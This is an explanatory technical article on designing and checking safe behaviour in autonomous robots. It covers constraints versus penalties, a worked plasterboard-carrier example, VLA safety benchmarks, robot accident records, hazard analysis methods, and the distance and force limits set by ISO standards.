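# Designing and checking safe behaviour in autonomous robots

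## What it means for a robot to behave well as well as do its task

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, then chooses and carries out its own movements without a person steering it from moment to moment. For decades, industrial robots worked inside metal cages, where an arm could safely swing at full speed because nobody could stand within its reach. Most robots in use today are still single-purpose industrial machines of that generation, about 5 million of them according to Rachman, Lemon and Brady's *What “Safe Robot” Means* (2026). But factories have been removing the cages. Liu and Tomizuka's *Robot Safe Interaction System for Intelligent Industrial Co-Robots* (2018) notes that Volkswagen and BMW brought people and robots together in final assembly in 2013. Robots are also coming to building sites, which never had cages. *Human-Robot Interaction & Sustainability* describes ShieldBot,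 a construction project developing a machine that uses two arms and a flexible third limb to install drywall panels, a job that usually takes several workers.

A robot can finish its job and still hurt somebody, block a fire door or make other people's work harder. Engineers therefore distinguish task performance from behaviour. Task performance is how well the robot achieves its assigned goal, for example how many loads it delivers per hour. Behaviour is how it acts toward the people and things around it while it pursues that goal.

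### A carrier in a corridor

In an invented example, a wheeled carrier moves plasterboard along a corridor used by workers. Its top speed is 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace. Its brakes can slow it by at most 1 m/s², and they act 0.2 s after a sensor detects something. At top speed, the carrier rolls 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 m before braking begins and another 1.5²/(2 × 1) = 1.125 m before it stops, for a total of 1.425 m.

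The state is the set of quantities that describe the situation at one moment. For the carrier, these are its own position, heading and speed, and the position and speed of each nearby worker. The state must include speed because stopping distance depends on it. A carrier braking from 0.5 m/s stops in less than a quarter of a metre, so it can't reach a worker standing 1 m ahead, but one braking from 1.5 m/s easily can. The control input is what the controller commands, here an acceleration. For a robot arm, Liu and Tomizuka instead suggest the joint positions and velocities as the state and the joint torques as the input.

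Control then runs in a loop that roboticists call sense-plan-act. The software estimates the state from sensor readings, predicts where people will go, plans a movement, computes the command to carry it out, and starts again with fresh readings.

Planning takes time, and people keep moving in the meantime. Predictions of where they will be also get less accurate the further ahead the software looks. A worker could be almost anywhere in the corridor ten seconds from now, and a carrier that had to allow for every possibility would never set off. Liu and Tomizuka address both problems with two planners that run side by side, an arrangement that goes back to Liu's Berkeley dissertation, *Designing Robot Behavior in Human-Robot Interactions* (2017). The slow planner uses a rough prediction of people's movements to work out an efficient route for the whole journey. The fast controller looks a short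 way ahead, allows for error in the prediction, and changes the next command if the planned one would bring the robot too close to somebody (engineers now call such a module a safety filter). The robot needs both planners, because a controller that looks only a short way ahead can steer it into a dead end.

On the test arm, the slow plan took an average of 0.341 s to compute, and the fast correction took less than a thousandth of a second. At top speed, the carrier would move half a metre while the arm waited for the slow plan and 1.5 mm while it waited for the fast correction.

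### A cost for the task, constraints for conduct

Liu and Tomizuka start from the dictionary sense of behaviour, conduct toward others, and turn it into an optimisation problem. Write $x$ for the state of everything in the scene, $x_R$ for the robot's own part of it and $u_R$ for the robot's control input. The robot is to choose its inputs so as to

$$\text{minimise } J_R(x,u_R)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad u_R\in\Omega,\quad x_R\in\Gamma,\quad \dot{x}_R=f(x_R)+g(x_R)\,u_R,\quad y_R=h_R(x),\quad x\in X_S .$$

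$J_R$ is the cost, a number that measures how badly the task is going. $\Omega$ is the set of commands that the motors and brakes can execute, and $\Gamma$ is the set of states that the robot's body allows, such as those in which every joint is within its range. The third condition describes how the robot moves in response to a command, and the fourth relates the sensor readings, $y_R$, to the true state. $X_S$ is the set of states acceptable to the other people in the scene, for instance all those in which nobody is closer to the robot than some minimum distance.

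Physics and hardware determine most of this. The designer chooses only $J_R$ and $X_S$, so any preference about how the robot behaves has to go into one or the other. It can be a penalty in $J_R$, which other terms can outweigh, or a constraint in $X_S$, which must hold however much it hurts task performance.

Their worked example uses both at once. A two-jointed arm hands a workpiece to a person's left hand and must stay clear of the right. With $\theta$ for the joint angles, $p_l$ and $p_r$ for the positions of the two hands, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the function that converts a point in space into the joint angles that reach it, the cost is

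$$J_R=\int_0^T \left(\|\theta(t)-\mathcal{D}(p_l(t))\|^2+\|u_R(t)\|^2\right)dt .$$

The first term grows with the arm's distance from the left hand, the second with the effort of moving. The constraint is that every point of the arm stay at least $d_{min}$ from the right hand:

$$X_S=\Big\{x:\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{C}(\theta)}\|p_r-p\|\ \ge\ d_{min}\Big\},$$

where $\mathcal{C}(\theta)$ is the space that the arm occupies. One person is thus the goal and the obstacle at the same time, which a rule such as "keep away from people" could not express. The example also has a gap, which Liu and Tomizuka leave open for simplicity. $X_S$ covers the right hand and nothing else. It puts no limit on how fast the arm arrives at the left hand, and it does not mention the person's head.

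To test the idea safely, Liu and Tomizuka had a person move in front of a depth camera while a simulated arm reacted on a screen, with $d_{min}$ set to 0.2 m. The arm kept at least that distance throughout. Without the fast controller, it would have been too close for about 80 time steps. The controller made its first correction eight steps before the arm would have come too close. The arm's only task was to hold its position, so this run tested the constraint but not the balance between constraint and cost. A second set-up tested both, using a real industrial arm that moved a workpiece around a box while a person shifted the box from a distance. Liu and Tomizuka acknowledge that the guarantee depends on assumptions about how people move, and that anyone determined to collide with an arm bolted to the floor can do so. They want softer mechanical safeguards as a backup.

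### Why a penalty is not a constraint

Suppose the carrier can save 20 seconds by taking a shortcut that passes 0.3 m from a worker. At full speed, the carrier rolls that far before its brakes respond. To discourage such shortcuts, the designer adds a penalty for close passes, measured in seconds so that it can be compared with delivery time.

The shortcut saves 20 seconds, so the carrier takes it if the penalty is 10 seconds and goes the long way if the penalty is 30. But if a stack of boards narrows the usual route so that the shortcut saves 40 seconds, the carrier takes the shortcut despite the 30-second penalty, although the worker is no less exposed than before. A constraint that sets the smallest permitted gap above 0.3 m rules out the shortcut however much time it would save.

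Published work contains worse cases than this. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions, the scores that a learning algorithm maximises, in research on self-driving cars. For nine of them, they could compare a trip in which the car drives well and then crashes halfway with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score, because the reward for progress along the road outweighed the penalty for the collision. Even under the strictest function, driving would still have scored better than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Real-world standards hardly apply to one of the nine, which came from a racing game, but they do apply to the others. Every team that described its method to Knox and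 colleagues had tuned the weights in its reward function by trial and error.

Designers usually raise the weight on a penalty until the robot looks well behaved, but sometimes no weight works. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small example in which $x$ must lie between 0 and $\pi/2$ and the aim is to make $\cos x$ as small as possible while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit, say 0.5. The answer is $x=\pi/6$. Replacing the condition with a penalty means minimising $\cos x + c\,\sin x$ instead. For any weight $c$ below 1, the minimum is at $x=\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1, double the limit. For any $c$ above 1, the minimum is at $x=0$, which respects the limit but gives the worst possible value of $\cos x$. No weight gives $\pi/6$, because the penalised curve bulges upward and its lowest point is always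 at one end. In convex problems, where the curves bend the other way, a suitable weight exists, but finding it generally means solving the constrained problem first.

Expressing a safety requirement as a minimum gap helps with accountability on a building site, because an inspector can measure whether the robot keeps that gap. If the requirement is expressed as a weight instead, an inspector can't check it this way, and somebody who halves the weight has relaxed the requirement in a change that can pass for routine tuning.

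The strongest argument for penalties, however, is that they always return an answer. Suppose a worker steps out of a doorway 1 m in front of the carrier, which is moving at full speed and needs 1.425 m to stop. If the carrier has no room to swerve, no command satisfies the constraint, and a solver that requires it to be met reports that the problem has no solution. A solver that uses a penalty instead can still rank full braking above coasting. Anyone who relies on constraints must therefore decide in advance what the robot does when they can't be met, and stopping is not always right. A walking robot needs power to balance, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto someone. Even standing still with its arms at its sides can be risky on a slippery floor or in a crowd, according to the researchers quoted in CMU Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* (2026).

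Penalties can also express degrees of preference. A gap of 1.2 m is more pleasant for the worker than one of 0.8 m, but there is no clear point between them at which the gap becomes acceptable. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a constraint imposes too sharp a boundary on a preference with no clear threshold. The sensible design for the carrier uses both, with a constraint that sets a minimum gap and a penalty that favours wider gaps when there is room.

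### Four demands that come apart

When people say a robot should "behave well", they often mean four things at once: it should finish its task, injure nobody, obey the rules of the place where it works, and be considerate to the people who share that place. A robot can fail any one of these demands while meeting the other three.

If a delivery of pipes blocks the corridor, the carrier robot might pull into a bay, out of everyone's way, and wait there until the shift ends. It would have hurt nobody and broken no rule, but it would not have delivered the plasterers' board.

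On another day the carrier delivers on time, keeps to the site speed limit and gives way at every door, but the overhanging corner of a panel it is carrying traps a worker's fingers against the wall. The site rules covered the carrier's speed but not the width of its load.

A carrier robot takes a shortcut at night, when the floor is empty, through an area that the site manager has closed until an inspection. It delivers its load early and there is nobody to injure or inconvenience, but it did not have permission to enter the area.

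The last failure is the easiest to overlook because every number in the log is in order. The carrier follows a worker with a heavy bucket down the whole corridor, always at exactly the permitted distance, and the worker hurries to get out of its way.

Meeting one demand can interfere with another. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an Agility Robotics humanoid that drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. This interrupts the robot's errand, whether or not it helps the person. Research on these demands is also uneven. Most of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) concern physical safety, and fewer address standards or social and ethical questions.

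### Whether a more capable robot behaves better

A robot's conduct has to be scored separately from its task performance. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts every run into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure. These categories reveal safety violations in runs where the robot finished its task. They also identify robots that avoid violations by doing nothing, such as a carrier that never leaves its charging point.

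Recent measurements concern vision-language-action models, which are controllers trained to turn camera images and written instructions into robot motions. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked these models against limits on things like contact force, spilling and shoving nearby objects. Across five models on the same simulated kitchen tasks, the success rate ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of runs that stayed within the limits varied only from 48.9% to 52.0%. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) also found clear differences in task success without matching gains in safety.

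*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 97 tasks in which the direct way to the goal is unsafe but a safe way exists. In one, the robot must move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle leans against the can for support. If the robot pulls the can away, the bottle falls, but an ordinary test still counts the run as a success because the can is on the plate. Of the runs that reached their goal, 70.84% were unsafe, and adding a general request to work safely reduced this only to 69.98%.

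That figure is not an estimate for everyday work, because Luo and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that contain a trap. Fan and colleagues used existing tasks unchanged, so their result is more informative. But on one of their tasks, every successful run of every model broke a limit, so the task or the limit may be at fault. These simulated kitchens also contained no people. In a small trial on a real robot arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

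The likely reason is that training and testing reward reaching the end point and do not penalise a rough path to it. A better planner with the same cost function is better at finding the 0.3 m shortcut. Fan and colleagues trained one model further on pairs of successful runs, in which one run stayed within the limits and the other did not. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, which suggests that the model had lacked a training signal more than skill.

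Greater capability helps reduce harm caused by clumsiness. Over 18,000 runs in the same study, 58% of failed runs broke a limit, compared with 22% of successful ones, although part of that gap exists because hard tasks lead to both more failures and more broken limits. Small error rates also add up. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot which makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day.

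Better perception and prediction also let a robot keep its constraints with less interference to its task. The carrier must hold its minimum gap from every place where the worker might be, so uncertainty about the worker's position adds to the gap it has to plan for. The CMU Robotics Institute's *Research Overview* describes a method for predicting human arm movements, developed in the laboratory that Liu now leads. Its largest error stayed under 4 cm in unfamiliar situations, 70% below other methods. By that comparison, the other methods would need about 13 cm of extra room, and in a narrow corridor the 9 cm difference can decide whether the carrier passes or waits. Better prediction helps only with what somebody has written into the constraint. In the handover example, perfect tracking of the left hand would make the arm reach it more accurately but no more gently.

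## Finding what can go wrong on a construction site or other shared workplace

A constraint protects people only from harm that somebody foresaw, so designing safe behaviour starts with hazard analysis, the search for what could go wrong. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a heavy load or a blocked exit. Its risk combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is.

### Robots on sites in 2026

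Small machines that repeat a single task have had the most success in construction so far, according to Thibault's *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (2026). Layout robots print the floor plan at full size on bare concrete, and drilling robots bore ceiling holes for the anchors that hold pipes and cable trays. In Britain, McLaren Construction has tested Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, on several sites. Spot's first tasks include photographing and scanning the work, comparing it with the digital model and patrolling for breaches of safety rules (Stanton, *McLaren Construction deploys autonomous robots on its sites*, 2026).

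Much heavier machines have now joined them. Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company, fits sensors and a computer to existing excavators so that they can dig with nobody in the cab. In August, Obando reported in *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (2026) that these excavators were working on projects for two large contractors. By October, investors valued the company at $4.1 billion (Dina, *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers*, 2026). No physical barriers separate the excavators from the rest of the site. Bedrock says the machine stops if a person gets too close and stays still until the area clears (Move the Needle, *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service*, 2026).

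Building sites are harder for robots than factories are. The layout changes from day to day, and an excavator reshapes the ground it has to dig next. Half-built walls and stacks of material block the view of both sensors and people. Loads are heavy and awkwardly shaped. Several companies work on the same site, so a crew that has never seen the robot may replace one that knows it. Delivery drivers and visiting architects may not know that there is a robot on site.

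### Deaths and injuries so far

Robert Williams, the first person known to have died in a robot accident, was 25 and worked at a Ford plant in Michigan. On 25 January 1979, he climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand, and the arm of a one-ton retrieval machine struck him. According to Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, he was sent there because of a fault in the inventory system, whereas according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, he went because the robot was slow. In both accounts, he was doing the robot's job while it was still running. The robot kept working for half an hour before anyone found him. His family argued that it had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning sound, and a jury ordered the manufacturer to pay $10 million.

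Fences, sensors and emergency stops have since become normal, but people still die inside the fences. On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old worker entered a robot cell, an enclosure that held three robots, to adjust a sensor. The worker had the operator restart the robots to check the repair, watched two complete cycles, and stepped into one robot's area during the third. The robot came down on the worker's head. This account comes from The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, which summarises the file from OSHA, the US Labor Department's safety inspectorate. In December 2024, an 18-year-old went into another enclosure to clean a sensor, and sensors at the entrance stopped the robot. A coworker at the control panel did not know he was there and reset the machine, according to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*.

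Such cases are common among deaths involving robots. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the descriptions in the US census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read every match. This identified 41 deaths, 34 involving stationary robots and 7 involving mobile ones. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power hit or crushed the victim. Maintenance appears in 24 of the descriptions. Of the 17 that specify the work, 12 describe clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault.

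The death most like what could happen with the plasterboard carrier happened in a bottled-water warehouse in December 2015. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) describes a driverless forklift that had stopped because its sensors detected an obstacle, probably a strip of plastic wrapping. Investigators believe that a worker reached under the raised forks, outside the area the sensors covered, and pulled the plastic away. The forklift then resumed its task, as its designers intended, and the forks came down on him. The manufacturer's manual required workers to press an emergency stop first, but these strips often set off the alarm, so workers had many chances to skip that step.

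Bedrock's excavators also wait for the area to clear. If they then resume without anyone's confirmation, a person the sensors can't see faces the same risk.

The best-documented accidents with construction robots involve remote-controlled demolition machines, which are not autonomous. In August 2019, Derek McLean died in a stairwell at a Glasgow shopping centre, trapped between the wall and a three-tonne machine he was driving upstairs. The judge who led the inquiry concluded that McLean had entered the machine's risk zone and moved a lever on the control unit at his waist, deliberately or by accident (Kerr, 2024, *Determination into the death of Derek McLean*). Inspectors found no fault in the machine. McLean worked for one subcontractor, but another company owned the machine and supervised him, and a principal contractor was in charge of both companies. The colleague who should have kept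 other people off the stairs had called in sick, and McLean was alone until a team of heating engineers found him.

Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Workers Severely Injured Using Demolition Robots* describes two more accidents. In one, an operator bumped his control unit against the machine while moving a cable, and the machine pinned him to a wall. In the other, an outrigger, one of the legs that steady the machine, came down on the operator's foot. His employer's hazard analysis had covered the swing of the arm but not the outrigger.

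Injury counts are much larger but include few construction cases. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, of which 64 involved mobile robots and 15 came from construction. The construction claims cost $85,821 on average, 11 times the average for all claims, but half of them cost $634 or less. Five falls, slips or trips accounted for 99% of the total cost of the construction claims, so the high average reflects a few bad falls more than robots hitting workers.

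Mobile robots caused 23 of the 77 severe-injury accidents in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), which draws on reports to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mainly severed fingers and broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. The carrier therefore needs sensors that can detect a foot near the floor as well as a standing body.

### What the records leave out

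The small number of construction cases does not show that robots are safe on building sites. The counts don't include the hours people spent near robots, so they can't give an accident rate. In Korea, 355 of the 369 robot accidents from 2009 to 2019 happened in manufacturing, but *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* points out that manufacturing also uses 89% of the country's industrial robots. All of these counts also end before excavators began paid work without operators.

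The choice of search terms also affects which cases are found. The US death census had no separate code for robots, and Layne, who did not search for terms such as "manipulator", thinks the count may be too low. A keyword search can also return irrelevant cases. The 20 cases in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot", from January 2019 to February 2024, include a death from natural causes. None of the 20 has a construction industry code. In Ohio, 55% of the claims had too little detail for Suresh and colleagues to tell whether the robot was in a cage.

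Injury records also omit events that injured nobody. A carrier could block a corridor a hundred times before a fire without appearing in any of them. The records are a good reason to examine maintenance and restarts closely, but an analyst who works only from past accidents will miss new hazards.

### Assessing the risks step by step

The international standard ISO 12100 sets out the usual procedure for machinery. The assessor first defines the machine's intended use and its limits. The carrier's intended use is to move plasterboard along one level corridor at up to 1.5 m/s. The assessor also lists foreseeable misuse, such as a worker riding on the carrier or loading it with pipes. If the site manager later wants to send the carrier up a ramp, someone has to assess that use separately.

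The next step is to list the people exposed, including the workers in the corridor, the loaders, the technician, the cleaners, other companies' crews, visitors and firefighters. They differ in what they know and what they can notice. Somebody wearing ear defenders won't hear a warning tone, and somebody carrying a door may not see the robot.

The assessor then looks for hazards in each phase of the robot's life: delivery, set-up, loading, driving, charging, cleaning, clearing jams, repair and restart. The list should also include rescue. When the demolition machine pinned its operator to the wall, a coworker could not move it with the remote control, and it took several attempts to free the operator. Posch describes a 1981 death in Japan in which the victim's colleagues did not know how to switch the robot off.

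Each hazard gets ratings for severity (whether the injury would heal), exposure (how often and how long people are in danger) and avoidability (whether they could get out of the way in time). Two or three levels for each are usually enough. The ratings help determine how reliable the protective equipment must be, and standards set numerical levels for that reliability. But a low exposure rating can be misleading. A technician may spend only minutes a week within reach of a robot's moving parts, yet more than half of the deaths that Layne found involved maintenance.

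The assessor then reduces the risk by changing the design where possible, adding safeguards where it isn't, and giving instructions for whatever risk remains. A design change can remove the hazard. A safeguard has to work every time, and people can get round it. The man who died in Japan had climbed over a fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had opened it. Instructions are weaker still, because everyone has to remember and follow them. CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes a die-cast operator who died in 1984, within weeks of a course that taught him to stay out of a running robot's reach, and whose coworkers had previously seen him within the robot's reach.

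In the Glasgow case, Kerr did not accept that the stairs were too steep for the machine or that a crane should have lifted it, and found no defect in the system of working. The only precautions Kerr accepted were that McLean could have stayed out of the risk zone or pressed the stop button. Kerr made no recommendations. McLean's family wanted operators to take off the control unit before approaching the machine, which would have been another instruction for them to follow. An inquiry has to judge what was reasonable on the evidence before it, but a designer can ask why a lever works when the person holding it is within the machine's reach. In 2022, McLean's employer pleaded guilty to breaching the regulation that requires British employers to assess risks, although prosecutors accepted that the breach did not cause his death.

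The table applies the procedure to five of the carrier's hazards. "Slight" means the injury normally heals, and "serious" means it may be permanent or fatal. The ratings are judgements made before any measure is in place, and another assessor might reasonably rate some hazards differently.

| Hazard | Severity, exposure, avoidability | Design | Safeguard | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: a worker steps out of a doorway 1 m ahead | Serious, frequent, hardly avoidable | Choose a route without doorways | Slow down before doorways and brake for people | Mark the carrier's lane on the floor |
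| Driving: an overhanging board traps fingers against the wall | Slight, frequent, sometimes avoidable | Hold the boards within the carrier's width | Block driving when a sensor detects a wide load | Teach loaders how to stack |
| Loading: the stack tips onto a loader | Serious, frequent, hardly avoidable | Carry the boards flat and low | Lock the wheels until the load clamp closes | Limit the number of boards |
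| Clearing a jam: the carrier restarts while a technician reaches underneath | Serious, rare, hardly avoidable | Enclose the wheels so that scraps can't jam them | Fit a lockable power switch and require a manual restart | Switch off and lock before reaching in |
| Evacuation: the carrier stops correctly for a person and blocks the escape route | Serious, rare, hardly avoidable | Use a corridor wide enough for people to pass | Link the carrier to the fire alarm and fit a hand release for the brakes | Show every crew the hand release |

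The doorway example shows why the order matters. At top speed, the carrier can't stop within 1 m, however good its sensors are. At 1.2 m/s, it stops in 0.24 + 0.72 = 0.96 m, which leaves 4 cm only if the worker stands still. The carrier also needs an up-to-date map to slow down in the right places, and another contractor may have cut a new doorway since the last update.

After choosing the measures, the assessor goes through the list again, because a measure can create a new hazard. For example, brakes that clamp when the power fails stop a runaway carrier, but they also prevent people from pushing it out of the way if it is blocking a fire exit.

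### Finding hazards when nothing is broken

In failure mode and effects analysis, a widely used way to find hazards, an analyst asks how each part of a machine could fail and what would happen if it did. For the carrier, the analyst would find worn brakes, a dirty sensor and a flat battery. The analyst might also realise that a flat battery could leave the carrier blocking a corridor. But the obvious remedy, a better battery, would not help when the carrier blocks the corridor because it has correctly stopped for somebody.

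System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. An accident can happen because a part breaks, or because a person or software gives the wrong command for the situation while every part works. The analyst starts by identifying the losses to prevent, such as a death in a fire, and the conditions that could lead to them, such as a carrier robot standing in an escape route while people are trying to leave.

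The analyst then draws a diagram showing which people and machines give commands to which others, and what information comes back. The site manager instructs the company that runs the carrier, and the company's staff send the carrier on deliveries. The carrier's software commands its motors and brakes, and the sensors report to the software. The fire alarm alerts the people in the building, but the diagram has no line from the alarm to the carrier.

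For every command on the diagram, the analyst asks four questions. Could it cause harm if nobody gives it, if somebody does give it, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or ends too soon? For the carrier's stop command, the answers are:

- Without the command, the carrier hits a worker.
- With it, the carrier may come to rest across an escape route.
- If it comes too late, the carrier can't stop in time.
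- If it ends too soon, the carrier moves off while a technician is still underneath, and if it lasts too long, the corridor stays blocked.

Finally, the analyst works out how each of these could happen. The carrier's software makes it wait whenever a person is ahead, and it receives no signal from the alarm. During an evacuation, people who can't get past gather in front of the carrier, which keeps it from moving even though the sensors, brakes and software all work as designed. The remedy is to require the carrier to clear the corridor when the alarm sounds, without driving at anybody. Engineers can later turn this requirement into a formal rule.

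The same analysis applies to the warehouse death. The forklift's sensors, brakes and restart function all worked. Its software commanded it to resume while a man was under the forks, because it treated the lack of a detected obstacle as proof that nobody was there. STPA also counts people as controllers, so the same questions apply to the coworker who pressed reset in December 2024 without knowing that somebody was inside.

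STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is, and its results depend on the team's diagram of the system. A team that leaves the fire alarm out of the diagram may miss the hazard of a blocked exit. Parts such as brakes also wear out, so a careful assessor uses both STPA and a method that looks for component failures.

On a building site, the diagram has to include the other companies. Suppose another contractor closes a stairwell for a week and the carrier's corridor becomes the only way out of that floor. The carrier, its software and its route haven't changed, but a blocked corridor could now trap everyone on the floor. The people who run the carrier can respond only if they know about the closure, so whoever closes the stairwell should have to tell them.

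## Meeting the distance, speed, force and reliability limits in standards and law

A hazard analysis can establish that the carrier must stop for people, but it doesn't settle how large a gap to keep, how hard a robot may touch somebody or how often a stop may fail. International standards set many of these limits. Following a standard is usually voluntary, but it makes obeying the law easier. In the European Union, authorities presume that a machine is safe enough to sell if it follows officially recognised standards that cover the legal requirements.

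### The main standard for industrial robots

ISO 10218 has two parts. Part 1 covers the robot itself and is mainly for manufacturers. Part 2 covers the finished installation. The current edition came out in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

Much of the new text states explicitly what careful readers had to infer from the 2011 edition. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, the working group's convenor, Nelson Shea (2025), counts more than 20 required safety functions in Part 1, up from just a few in the 2011 edition. A safety function is a part of the control system that people rely on for protection, such as one that stops the arm when a gate opens. Nelson Shea expects every manufacturer to have gaps to fill before the 2011 edition lapses, probably in spring 2027.

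The new edition also divides robots into two classes, which affect how reliable their safety functions must be. Class I is for small robots that can exert little force, and ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists a new test that measures the greatest force each arm can produce. The standard also covers cybersecurity for the first time, as far as it affects safety. For example, an intruder could remove a safeguard by raising the speed limit in a networked controller.

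The rules for robots that share space with people used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066 (2016). The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates them and is stricter about vocabulary. Vendors sell "collaborative robots", but *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) lists "collaborative application" among the newly defined terms. The application includes the robot, tool, workpiece, program and intended use. A light, padded arm may be harmless when it hands over foam blocks but dangerous when it holds a knife, so assessing the arm alone isn't enough. Companies that buy a robot and install it themselves must also assess the application, although Nelson Shea warns that many think Part 2 doesn't apply to them.

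The plasterboard carrier falls outside ISO 10218. Hartmann and colleagues list mobile-platform applications among the standard's exclusions, along with service robots that deal with the public. The nearest standards are ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, and the American R15.08, for industrial mobile robots. The distance formula in ISO 10218 was written for industrial arms, so applying it to the carrier only illustrates what determines a safe gap.

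### How far away the robot must stay

One way to protect people is to make the robot stop before anyone can reach it, which engineers call speed and separation monitoring. The smallest gap at which this still works is the protective separation distance, $S_p$. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out its terms, which add up to

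$$S_p = v_h(T_r+T_s)+v_rT_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r .$$

Suppose the carrier and a worker are heading straight for each other. The carrier keeps its speed $v_r$ during the reaction time $T_r$ and covers $v_rT_r$, then brakes for a time $T_s$ over a distance $S_s$. The worker walks at speed $v_h$ throughout and covers $v_h(T_r+T_s)$. The other terms are allowances for how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor registers it ($C$), and for error in the measured positions of the worker ($Z_d$) and the carrier ($Z_r$).

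ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards, uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. With 0.3 m for all the allowances together, the carrier needs these distances:

| Part of the gap | At 1.5 m/s | At 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's travel | 1.6 × (0.2 + 1.5) = 2.72 m | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) = 1.12 m |
| Carrier's travel before braking | 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 m | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 m |
| Carrier's braking distance | 1.5² / 2 = 1.125 m | 0.5² / 2 = 0.125 m |
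| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Protective separation distance | about 4.4 m | about 1.6 m |

The carrier's stopping distance at top speed is 1.425 m, less than a third of the total. Most of the gap is needed because the worker keeps walking while the carrier stops. For the same reason, another tenth of a second of reaction time at top speed would add 0.31 m.

A controller usually needs the answer the other way round, as the highest speed it may use at the current distance $S$. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses such a limit. If the robot brakes evenly at $a_s$ and $C$ stands for all the allowances, solving the formula for speed gives

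$$v_{max}=\sqrt{v_h^2+(a_sT_r)^2+2a_s(S-C)}-a_sT_r-v_h .$$

For the carrier, this gives a speed limit of 1.03 m/s when the worker is 3 m away, 0.65 m/s at 2 m and 0.2 m/s at 1 m. Below 0.62 m, the carrier must be stationary. The limit at 1 m matters for the doorway hazard because 1.2 m/s is slow enough only if the worker stands still. If the worker walks towards the carrier, the carrier must pass the doorway at no more than 0.2 m/s.

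Many installations use a simpler method. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), industrial users usually surround the robot's workspace with a light curtain that stops the robot when somebody crosses it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells where a laser scanner monitors an inner and an outer field. The robot runs at normal speed while both are empty, slows in proportion to how far a person has crossed the outer field, and stops when the person enters the inner one. If the carrier's fields ended at 0.62 m and 4.45 m, its speed would always stay within the formula's limit, and it would lose little time. At 3 m, for example, it would travel at 0.93 m/s, where the formula allows 1.03 m/s.

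The result is only as good as the assumed walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* used 0.8 m/s for a small robot arm because the workspace was small, and its figures give a separation distance of roughly 0.35 m. At 1.6 m/s, the same arm would need over half a metre. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the allowance $C$ to cover irregular changes in walking pace. This is reasonable for an arm that stops in a fraction of a second, but the carrier takes 1.7 s. Even if its entire 0.3 m allowance were available for changes of pace, it would cover a worker walking only 0.18 m/s faster than assumed. Somebody running at 3 m/s would cover 5.1 m in 1.7 s and hit the carrier while it was still moving.

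### How hard it may touch someone

A robot that hands objects to people cannot keep them 4 m away, so ISO/TS 15066 offers a second method, power and force limiting, which permits contact that stays below set limits for the body part involved. Each body part has a force limit and a pressure limit, because the same push can do more damage with a board's corner than with its flat side.

When a robot traps a body part, the 2016 document allows up to 65 N on the face, 130 N on a lower leg and 140 N (about the weight of 14 kg) on a hand. The limits double for a brief knock from which the person can recoil, except on the face and skull, where the document allows no such contact. The pressure limits mark the onset of pain, well before serious injury, because they come from an experiment in which 100 healthy adults reported when a growing pressure started to hurt.

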